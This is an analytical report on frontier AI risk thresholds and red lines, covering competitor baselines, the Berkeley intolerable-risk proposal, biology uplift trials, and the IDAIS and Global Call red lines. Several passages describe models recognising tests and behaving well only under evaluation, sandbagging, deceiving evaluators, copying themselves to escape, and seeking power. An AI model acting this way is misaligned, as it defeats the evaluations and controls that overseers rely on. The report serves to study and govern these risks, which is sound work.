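Every measure of marginal risk needs a baseline, because a model that repeats a school chemistry book adds nothing to the danger the book already poses. Problems arise when the baseline includes other companies' models.

Companies take rivals into account in two ways. Meta does so in its threshold. A model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, so it does not reach that level if another available model could do the same. The second way is a clause that lets a company relax its response. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", since its own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI has a similar clause. Version 3 of Google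 DeepMind's framework, unlike version 2, lets the company cite marginal risk relative to competitors when justifying a release.

OpenAI attached conditions to its clause when it announced the 2025 revision. It said that before adjusting its requirements, it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make the clause much harder to abuse, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

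#### Ten small steps

Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1 per cent a year before anyone releases a capable model. Ten companies then release models one after another, and each model raises the chance by one percentage point. Every company has promised not to release a model that adds more than two points, measured from the risk just before its release.

| After release number | Chance of an attack each year | Added to the previous level | Added to the original level |
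|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | – | – |
| 1 | 2% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 3% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 3 | 4% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 10 | 11% | 1 point | 10 points |

All ten companies keep their promise, and none has lied or made a mistake in its estimates. Each has added half of its limit, but together they have added five times that limit. If the companies had measured from the original 1 per cent, the third would have had to stop or improve its safeguards, and the chance would have stayed at 3 per cent. Over ten years, the probability of at least one attack is about 26 per cent at that level and about 69 per cent at the level the ten companies reached. One company could reach the same result by releasing ten successive versions of its own model and comparing each with the last.

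Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and either model alone would raise the chance of an attack from 1 to 11 per cent. If one company withdrew its model, the chance would stay at 11 per cent because the other model would still be available. Each company can therefore show that its own model adds no risk, and neither model "uniquely" enables an attack, even though the two models together raised the chance by ten percentage points.

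A fixed baseline avoids this, and some companies already use one. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's comparable threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A rival's new release does not move either baseline, so the companies can detect the accumulated danger, but the clauses about competitors let them give it less weight when they decide how to respond.

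#### Whether restraint helps

The argument for these clauses is that a company acting alone may give up a great deal without making anybody safer. In the earlier example, 1,000 people a year want help with a weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it to kill 50 or more people. A careful company's filters turn away 990 of them. If all 990 go to a rival that offers an equally capable model without filters, 1,000 people still get help and the chance of an attack is still 1 in 100 a year. The filters' only effect is to inconvenience the legitimate biologists they also turn away.

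It could even make things worse, because the careful company may lose customers and income to the careless one, and with them its influence over what others do. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put companies at a disadvantage when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI similarly argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that a laboratory holding back on its own can lose ground to its competitors.

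This argument is correct about the example, but only if all 990 people find the rival's model and get equally good help from it. If one in ten gave up instead, because the other model was harder to reach, less reliable or more likely to attract the police, the filters would keep 99 people from getting help. Removing the filters would then add about 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, which is five times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for an accident on that scale. An increase in risk can therefore be intolerable even when it is small compared with the risk a rival has already created.

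The rival's model may also stop providing dangerous help. If it runs behind an interface, its owner can add filters later, or a court can order the owner to do so. A company that has relaxed its own safeguards in the meantime may then be the main remaining source of that help. The excuse is much stronger when the rival has published its weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A clause limited to comparable models whose weights are already public would keep most of what is reasonable in the argument and deny companies the excuse in the many cases where the rival could still add safeguards.

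*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that when companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard lowers the baseline for the rest. A company considering relaxing its standard should therefore count the relaxations that will follow at other companies, as well as the harm its own model does. It is the party least likely to do so, because it will see those later decisions as other companies' responsibility.

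Altman and Brockman propose that developers accept shared limits, under which each would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing the next threshold. If every serious competitor accepted these limits, there would be little reason to keep a clause about careless rivals. The two suggest starting with how well people can monitor a model, but do not specify where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

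## The Berkeley proposal for concrete thresholds

Most company frameworks set their limits in words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which two testers can interpret differently. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, named eight categories of intolerable risk and recommended more definite thresholds for each. They also suggested numerical thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for models that deceive their testers.

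The Berkeley proposal is still the most direct attempt to fill the gap in the Seoul text, but its authors write that they "do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes" and offer it as a template for developers and governments. They use "red line" for the point that must never be reached, such as a model copying itself, and would set the threshold several levels earlier so that a developer still has time to act.

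### How the list grew

The researchers held a round table in Berkeley on 12 November 2024 and published a first draft that month. On 16 December they ran an online workshop for people from universities, companies, civil society and government, whose comments led to large changes. The participants did not necessarily endorse the result.

The draft covered only the malicious use of dangerous abilities. By February the authors had come to think that the most likely harms were those that build up slowly as people rely on AI in critical services, such as discrimination and job losses. Their final definition therefore includes inequality, economic loss, severe harm to public safety and human rights, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The cause may be an attacker, a malfunction or an unintended chain of events.

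| Category | When the risk becomes intolerable, in short |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | The model is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and manuals for planning or carrying out an attack |
| Cyberattacks | It can help to create new or highly sophisticated attacks, outpaces defenders, or exposes targets that were previously safe |
| Model autonomy | It can copy itself or escape, do open-ended research that contributes to critical steps in improving models, substantially speed up research in sensitive fields, or serve in offensive autonomous weapons |
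| Persuasion and manipulation | It beats existing methods of extracting secrets or cloning identities for fraud, or its misinformation causes immediate severe harm that can spread |
| Deception | It can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
| Toxicity | It complies with requests for illegal toxic content, or its output is strongly linked to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
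| Discrimination | Its bias exceeds acceptable industry standards and causes a substantial disparity in outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate remedies, leaving large groups with no means to live |

Most rows still need a number. The proposal gives examples of how to add one, using letters in place of percentages. In one, a model speeds up machine learning research by *y* per cent, with a corresponding *z* per cent rise in the likelihood of losing control. This pairs an ability with a probability, which the company frameworks don't do, but it leaves the reader to find *z*, which is the hard part.

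### The principles behind the thresholds

Raman and colleagues argue for setting rough, "good, not perfect" thresholds now, erring on the side of safety, and revising them later. Evidence about rare disasters is scarce, and a developer that waits for reliable estimates may get them only after a disaster.

The Berkeley proposal places an AI model's effect on a scale from detectable through substantial to severe, and recommends setting the threshold for intolerable risk at about the substantial level. The gap between substantial and severe is a margin of safety in case testers miss some of a model's abilities, attackers improve the model after release, or the computing power needed to improve it becomes cheaper.

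How early to set a threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself. A company can often patch vulnerable software, while physical defences against a biological or chemical attack are slower and more expensive. The Berkeley paper therefore suggests setting a firm limit for CBRN weapons sooner than for cyberattacks.

The proposal also sets conditions for the tests. Testers should have a version of the model that does not refuse their requests, try to strengthen it with extra training or tools, and recruit enough people to get a meaningful result. A developer can compare the threshold with either the average result or, more cautiously, the top of the range of plausible results. If that range includes the threshold, the developer should run a larger study.

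The proposal is less clear about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. It says that some thresholds may call only for stronger risk management, without an immediate halt. That is reasonable for an early warning, but the proposal also says that a model over the threshold presents an intolerable risk. Under paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, a company must stop if safeguards cannot bring a risk below the threshold.

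### The 25-point threshold for weapons

The proposed threshold for CBRN weapons applies to every relevant stage of an attack. A model presents an intolerable risk if, at any stage, it does one of the following:

- It raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or a similar quality of an attack plan by at least 25 points out of 100.
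- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to an expert's level, where testers measure performance against experts and the gain is at least 10 points.

The figure of 25 matches a "Yellow Line" that Anthropic had already set, a 25-point gain in accuracy. Anthropic's higher "Red Line" was the point at which a non-expert reached expert level. Anthropic called that point a "substantial" lowering of barriers, whereas the Berkeley proposal describes it as severe and recommends that companies act earlier. The proposal is therefore stricter than Anthropic's, but it does not derive the 25 points from any number of deaths or probability of an attack.

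Its implied tolerance is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the increase in each attempt's chance of success. The figures in the table below are illustrative and assume one attempt a decade. In the last three rows, an attack has four stages, all of which must succeed.

| What the model does | Chance of a successful attack, before and after | Added risk per year | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
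| Adds 25 points to the attack as a whole | 10% → 35% | 1 in 40 | Yes |
| Adds 25 points to one stage, when each starts at 50% | 6.3% → 9.4% | 1 in 320 | Yes |
| Adds 25 points to one stage, when each starts at 10% | 0.01% → 0.035% | 1 in 40,000 | Yes |
| Adds 24 points to every stage, when each starts at 50% | 6.3% → 30% | 1 in 42 | No |

The figure in the first row is 125 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people or more, and the figure in the second is about 16 times the limit. A 25-point gain in overall success would meet the limit only if somebody attempted an attack less than once in 1,250 years. By this measure the threshold is not conservative, although it was meant to be.

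The last two rows show a different problem. A model that adds 24 points at every stage stays under the threshold, although it adds about 950 times as much risk as the model in the row above, which crosses it. The proposal does include guidance to consider how abilities interact, but its numerical test covers one stage at a time. An additional limit on all the stages combined could fix this, though someone would then have to estimate the chance of success at each stage.

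The test also treats a gain in the accuracy of plans as an equal gain in the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose only one accurate plan in 100 leads to a successful attack, because the attacker still has to obtain materials, do the work and avoid the police. Adding 25 points to the accuracy of plans would then add only 0.25 points to the chance of success, or about 1 in 4,000 a year, which is close to HSE's limit. The same 25-point figure can therefore be very lax or fairly strict, depending on what the testers measured.

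### What trials have found

When Raman and colleagues were writing, the published trials had found little uplift. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an OpenAI study with 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4, and an exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans.

Two studies published in February 2026 used stronger models, mostly from the middle of 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models, and the others had only the internet. Accuracy across all the tasks was about 5 per cent for those with only the internet and just over 17 per cent for those with the models.

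Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus. A randomly chosen half had the internet and AI models without the usual safety filters.

| Study | Task | Internet only | With AI | Gain in points |
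|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A coding task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A test on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A test on virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 |
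| Hong and colleagues | The core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

Two of the six results exceed 25 points, but both are scores on computer tasks, not on attack plans or attacks. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The gap between the computer and laboratory results suggests that the difference may be large.

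The troubleshooting result can pass or fail depending on which version of the Berkeley threshold the tester applies. The gain of 22.6 points falls short of 25. But experts scored 22.2 per cent on the same test, so novices with AI did better than the experts and went far beyond the halfway point.

The laboratory trial is the strongest evidence that the models of mid-2025 were below the threshold. To reach it, they would have had to raise the completion rate for the core sequence by 25 points, from 6.6 to 31.6 per cent, but the top of the confidence interval implies a rise of only about 11 points. The result for growing cells is less reassuring, since a rough calculation from the trial's numbers puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 29. That range includes 25 points, so the cautious version of the Berkeley test would call for a larger study.

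The models have also improved since the laboratory trial. RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio reviewed the trial's conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice on a computer-based step, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Some of the difficulty that seemed to come from a lack of manual skill therefore came from bad advice, and a trial with newer models could find a larger effect.

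People may also fail to use a model's full capabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. Leading models already match or exceed human experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that need both biology and programming.

In April 2026 Anthropic published trials of its Claude Mythos Preview model. The company asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure, and graders checked each one for 18 kinds of critical failure. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet, but none of them wrote a complete protocol.

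The improvement from one model to the next, 2.3 failures out of 18, is about 13 percentage points. Two improvements of that size would total more than 25 points, so this threshold also needs a fixed baseline.

### What Anthropic did about uplift

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 trials of Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards.

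In June 2026, Anthropic described its Mythos-class models as posing "a substantial risk of uplift" because of their abilities in biology and cybersecurity. It released the new model in two forms, making Claude Fable 5 available for general use with safeguards that block high-risk tasks and restricting access to Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards. Anthropic tuned the safeguards so cautiously that they sometimes refuse harmless requests.

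Raman and colleagues also use "substantial" for an intolerable level of help, although Anthropic did not tie the word to a 25-point gain. If the two meanings are close, whether Fable 5 crossed the Berkeley threshold depends on whether safeguards are considered. The Seoul commitments take them into account, while Raman and colleagues wanted some thresholds to apply regardless of safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues' results support that caution, since 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. But those models predate the filters on Fable 5, which Anthropic considers robust enough for general release. If the filters work as well as Anthropic believes, ignoring them would keep a useful model from the public because of a risk that the company has mostly removed. A better rule might be to ignore a safeguard until outsiders have tried and failed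 to defeat it. Safeguards on models with published weights should still be ignored, because anybody can retrain those models.

### The 60 per cent threshold for deception

A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task so that its developer thinks it harmless. Other thresholds would then fail too, because the test results they rely on would be misleading. Raman and colleagues therefore treat deception of evaluators as intolerable in itself.

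They found no reliable way to detect such deception directly, so they proposed testing whether a model can tell a test from real use, which it must do to behave differently in the two. A model meets their preliminary threshold if it can do this correctly at least 60 per cent of the time, "barring strong evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that it has the aims its developers intended. Guessing would be right half the time. They write that developers should stop scaling up a model that meets the threshold and handle it with serious caution.

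The authors are less confident in this number than in the general principle, and suggest that regulators rely mainly on the principle. They worry most that a clever model could answer at random whenever it was asked whether it was in a test, and so score 50 per cent however much it knew.

A model could also reach 60 per cent by guessing. This would happen about a quarter of the time in a trial with 20 transcripts and about 3 per cent of the time in one with 100. If six in ten transcripts come from tests, a model can reach 60 per cent by always answering "test".

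A single accuracy score also combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. Suppose two models each see 100 tests and 100 real conversations, and each correctly identifies which is which 60 per cent of the time. Both misbehave whenever they think a conversation is real.

| | Tests it recognises | Real conversations it recognises | How often it misbehaves in tests | How often it misbehaves in real use |
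|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 5% | 25% |
| Model B | 25 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 75% | 95% |

Model B would do more damage if a company released it, but its developers would catch it almost at once, whereas Model A might get through a short round of testing. A better threshold would be based on the share of tests that a model recognises and how much its behaviour then changes.

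### Models that recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in twelve models in September 2026. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange was an evaluation. For each model, they picked the set of questions that best revealed its ability to recognise evaluations.

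The twelve models had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each company's family outscored the older ones.

A model's AUROC sets a minimum for the accuracy it can reach with equal numbers of tests and real conversations and the best cut-off. A score of 0.76 means at least 65 per cent accuracy, and 0.89 means at least 76 per cent, so all twelve models are over the Berkeley threshold. On an earlier benchmark from 2025, which Li and colleagues built on, models scored up to 0.83, or at least 70 per cent accuracy, so the best models had passed the threshold within a year of the proposal.

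These figures show what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound. They did not test whether the models answered honestly, a gap that also worried the Berkeley authors. The choice of questions could change a score by up to 0.08, enough to move a borderline model across the 60 per cent line. The source of the real conversations mattered too, because all the models judged those with Claude to look more like real use than those with other models.

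There is also evidence that models recognise evaluations without being prompted. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some test runs. Anthropic found that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training.

No developer appears to have stopped scaling because of such results. Researchers have responded by measuring the problem and trying to work around it, for example by altering a model's internal signals so that it no longer treats a conversation as a test. Several groups found that this changes how models behave on safety tests, which suggests that recognising a test does affect results. The method also offers a more useful threshold than 60 per cent, because a developer could limit how much a model's behaviour may change when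 those signals are altered.

If every leading model has crossed the threshold, then either the whole industry has been running an intolerable risk since 2025 or the threshold was too low. The exception for "strong evidence of alignment" does not settle which is true, because much of that evidence comes from tests that become less reliable when models recognise them. The threshold seems too low to justify a halt, since recognising a test falls far short of exploiting it, but it would have worked well as a reason to stop trusting test results on their own.

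A model can also cause harm by making the opposite mistake and taking real use for a test. Suppose testers tell a model that it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. A model that always assumes it is in a test would score 50 per cent and easily pass the Berkeley threshold, but it might attack real companies' systems because it believed they were part of the test. In 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its August Risk Report attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

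### Discrimination, job losses and the word "intolerable"

The remaining thresholds deal mostly with harms that accumulate. Company frameworks rarely cover these harms, and Raman and colleagues think that focusing on catastrophic misuse lets developers avoid responsibility for them. For example, a biased model used by thousands of lenders would turn away the same kind of applicant at all of them, whereas a biased loan officer affects applicants at only one bank.

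Gradual harm can be intolerable. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine because workers exposed to it developed cancer, not because of a single accident. The fraud in the earlier example would harm the pensioners just as much whether or not anyone used the model to start an epidemic.

The problem is the thresholds themselves. A model crosses the toxicity threshold when it complies with requests for illegal content, but the proposal specifies no rate. On a literal reading, a model that complied with one such request in a million would cross the threshold, and probably every widely used model already has.

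The discrimination threshold refers to "acceptable industry standards", so if the whole industry is biased, its standards may be too. The proposal also mentions a rule of thumb that outcomes differ little if the ratio between groups is from 0.8 to 1.2. If a model approves 60 per cent of one group's loan applications and 45 per cent of another's, the ratio is 0.75 and the model fails. A fraud detector that wrongly freezes 3 in 10,000 accounts in one group and 4 in 10,000 in another has the same ratio, although the difference is only one account in 10,000. The proposal acknowledges that the ratio means little unless evaluators also check people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

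The proposal's breadth also weakens the word "intolerable". Under the Seoul commitments, companies promise to stop when a risk is intolerable, but Raman and colleagues do not want that response for every category. In their case study on misinformation, they write that the risk may not call for stalling development. They also ask whether it is already too late to set a threshold, since many experts consider the persuasive effects of leading models unacceptable now. A company that has passed several "intolerable" limits without stopping may find it easier to do the same with the limit for biological weapons.

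In their principles, the Berkeley researchers suggest that regulators forbid the use of a model in sensitive fields, such as healthcare and lending, when its risks are too uncertain, well before those risks become critical. They also point to safety rules for particular products, such as a US limit of about 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate of emergency injectors. A health regulator could ban a chatbot from giving diagnoses while people keep using it to plan holidays, because only the diagnostic use is intolerable and stopping that use is enough.

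This approach suits discrimination and much misinformation, but not job losses, which come from the ordinary use of many companies' models. The Berkeley threshold also depends on whether there are remedies such as a basic income, so the same model could be tolerable in a country with generous benefits and intolerable in one without them. A developer cannot introduce a basic income, so under this threshold it could only withhold the model until a government acted.

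## Red lines proposed by scientists and campaigners

The Berkeley researchers used "red lines" to mean outcomes that must never happen, and they set their thresholds some way short of them. Other scientists and a large international campaign have asked governments to agree on red lines.

A red line forbids an outcome or behaviour whatever the benefits, whereas crossing a threshold only triggers a response. A hospital needs both. Its surgeons must never operate on the wrong patient, however many other operations go well. But the hospital cannot prevent every infection, so it might close an operating theatre if more than 2 per cent of patients caught one. Unlike the ban on operating on the wrong patient, the infection threshold requires someone to decide how many cases are acceptable.

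Under paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, a severe risk is intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a company may build almost anything if its safeguards are good enough. A red line applies regardless of safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the idea of red lines to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints.

### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, ten weeks before the Seoul summit, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out five red lines.

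| Line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | Word that sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create a system at least as able, without explicit human approval and assistance | None |
| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Help people design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | "substantially" |
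| Cyberattacks | Carry out, on its own, attacks that cause financial losses or equivalent harm | "serious" |
| Deception | Mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood of crossing the other lines | "consistently" |

The last line protects the other four, much as the Berkeley threshold for deception protects that proposal's other tests.

The scientists phrased all five red lines as prohibitions, but four depend on a word of degree. As worded, a model could help a little with weapons or occasionally deceive its testers without crossing a line. These four are closer to thresholds without numbers, and two testers could disagree about whether a model had crossed one, just as they could about what counts as "meaningful" help in a company's framework.

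To justify the red lines, the scientists write that unsafe AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes, and they recall the cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. They do not explain why they chose these five lines or why they set each where they did. They are much more specific about enforcement. They propose that governments register models and training runs above certain sizes, and let companies sell worldwide only if their home country's rules pass an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines. The Seoul commitments contain none of these measures.

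On the second day, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The officials were enthusiastic. 01.AI later signed the Seoul commitments.

The scientists had planned to extend the list at later meetings. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* sums up the 2024 Venice meeting as a call to treat AI safety as a "global public good", and the July 2025 Shanghai meeting as a response to the risk of misalignment. Both summaries focus on international cooperation rather than on where any red line should be. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists a researcher at Anthropic and an official of Singapore's technology regulator among the Venice signatories, so support had by then spread beyond universities.

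Zeng, Guan and colleagues in Beijing have argued for red lines that bind both advanced AI and the people and organisations behind it, to prevent existential risks. The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also has red lines, but crossing one does not necessarily lead to restrictions on development or release, so they work more like thresholds than prohibitions.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

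Before the Paris summit, the non-profit The Future Society ran a consultation on what the summit should achieve. Thousands of citizens and experts took part, and they prioritized clear and enforceable red lines, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The result suggests that people want such lines but does not show where they would draw them.

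The Future Society then helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which it manages with the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA). They launched it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, asking governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025).

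About 200 prominent people and 50 organisations had signed the call for governments to set red lines when it launched, and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. One of the organisations is Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments but not published limits of its own.

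The campaign deliberately endorses no particular line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. It offers ten examples. Six concern what people do with AI: letting it decide on nuclear launches, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, conducting mass surveillance, passing off a machine as a person, harming children, and manipulating whole populations. The other four concern the systems themselves: dangerous cyber abilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can switch off. The list is much wider than the two dangers that ministers named in Seoul.

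The campaign argues for red lines on both moral and diplomatic grounds. It describes them as the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree, since all of them want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. This is a good reason to start with red lines, but it favours prohibitions that require little sacrifice. The United States and China have already agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. States will find it harder to agree on red lines for abilities that companies are selling.

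The organisers also report that participants in six workshops independently identified the same six dangers, though the workshops were not very independent because the same groups were involved in them. One was a round table in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries, which The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes as directly informed by the campaign. Its participants covered all six dangers and added two, AI control of critical infrastructure and threats to human rights and justice.

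The round table's specific lines show that people can agree on a heading without agreeing on a rule. One line would bar any system from public release if it could shift beliefs on a scale that threatens the autonomy of "a large proportion of users". To test this, participants suggested studying whether AI raises people's ability to manipulate others beyond an acceptable level, but someone would still have to set that level. The Future Society notes that the lines do not represent a full consensus.

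Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) instead calls for prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Such a prohibition could cover a welfare system that wrongly cuts off a few hundred families, a harm far too small to count under any company's framework.

### Where the deadline stands

Governments are about to miss the deadline for agreeing on international red lines for frontier models. In early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, they had not agreed on any.

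The campaign's own timetable was more modest than its appeal, because it would only have started treaty talks by the end of 2026, even if everything had gone to plan. States would endorse a first set of lines at the AI summit in India in February, a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a fuller list, and a UN resolution or a group of ministers would open the negotiations by December.

After the Indian summit, Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was drifting into a void. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that in Geneva the UN Secretary-General was still speaking of "any future agreement". Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris in November that contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. Later that month, according to Euronews' *UN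 chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), the Secretary-General asked countries for safeguards within a year, a period that would end almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

The organisers have changed what they ask for. On 24 September 2026, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), they and their partners urged governments to open negotiations at once and to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, until it can be done safely. They want governments to turn the limits that companies have set for themselves into a common threshold for this danger, verified by independent experts, which is roughly what the Seoul text lacked.

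### What it would take to test one line

The line against self-replication should be one of the easier ones to apply, though a tester would still have to make several choices. According to the OECD post, it is easier to define than power seeking because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

To copy itself without help, a model must obtain its own weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, start a working copy there, and keep the copy running when somebody tries to remove it. A model that succeeded at each step half the time would complete all four about once in 16 attempts. In 100 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once, and a single escaped copy might be enough to cause harm. The Beijing line forbids a system to "be able to" copy itself, but does not specify a success rate.

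The first step also depends on whether the developer has published the model's weights, because a model can download published weights. Two identical models could therefore fall on opposite sides of the line if only one developer published its model's weights.

The tester must then decide what counts as a copy. AI agents often hand parts of a job to other instances of the same model through the developer's interface. It seems reasonable not to count these, because no weights move and the developer can shut down every instance. What counts as approval is also unclear. A user who tells an agent to use whatever it needs has arguably approved a copy, though hardly explicitly. The Beijing scientists also require human assistance, so a model that can copy itself unaided would break their rule even if an engineer ordered the copy. The campaign's version requires only authorisation.

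The largest choice is whether the line applies to what a model can do or to what it does. The Beijing scientists forbid the ability, and so does the campaign, although it lists self-replication among "behaviors". The OECD post describes a system that actually copies itself without approval. The two kinds of line give different results:

| What happens | Line on behaviour | Line on capability |
|---|---|---|
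| Testers order a model to copy itself inside a sealed laboratory, and it succeeds | Not crossed | Crossed |
| A model could copy itself but never tries in a million conversations | Not crossed | Crossed |
| During a routine job, a model copies itself to another server without asking | Crossed | Crossed |
| During a routine job, a model tries to copy itself and cannot find a computer | Probably not crossed | Not crossed, if it would always fail |

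The last case is perhaps the most alarming, because the model lacked only the skill to succeed, and neither red line covers it. A red line on behaviour should therefore cover attempts as well as successes.

The two lines also need different tests. To measure the ability, a tester gives the model good tools, removes its tendency to refuse, orders it to copy itself and counts the successes. To measure the behaviour, the tester gives the model ordinary work in which a copy would be useful, does not mention copying, and sees whether it makes one.

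The second test can never show that the rate is zero. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the model might still copy itself in one conversation in 100. Showing that it does so less than once in a million would take about three million clean trials. Even those would show little if the model could detect that it was being tested, as leading models often can. The tester therefore needs to know what rate is low enough, but the red line was supposed to make that unnecessary.

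A red line based on a system's capabilities gives an earlier warning, which matters because an escaped copy may be hard to recall. The 2022 forum post *Where are the red lines for AI?* compares a capable AI system to dynamite, which is dangerous even with no match nearby. It argues that people should treat a system that would be dangerous with internet access as dangerous even without it, because somebody may connect it later.

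A model that can rent servers and install software for a customer can probably also copy itself to new servers, so a strict ban on that ability would forbid many useful agents. It would make more sense to set a capability threshold that requires strong containment once a model can copy itself, and a red line that requires halting its use if it ever tries to do so without approval.

### Vague lines

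Critics object that the lines are too vague to enforce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes the same complaint about thresholds that rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift".

The OECD post replies that vagueness can be reduced over time. Regulators and experts would first identify cases that are clearly acceptable and cases that are clearly not, then use case studies to shrink the grey area between them. For power seeking, the post suggests forbidding actions that leave a system with a substantially greater ability to achieve goals in future. That definition still needs work, since an agent that installs a better program for its user arguably meets it. The method is sound, and courts have long refined legal rules in a similar way, but it needs a body with the authority to decide the cases, and none exists for frontier AI.

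Several participants in the London round table proposed asking international courts to apply the existing weapons treaties to AI. They preferred this to writing new definitions, because a newly negotiated treaty might be weaker.

### Lines that nobody can check

The OECD post says that developers of large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line, because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough and users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. It adds that a full analysis would likely show the models crossing the line, because they learn by imitating people.

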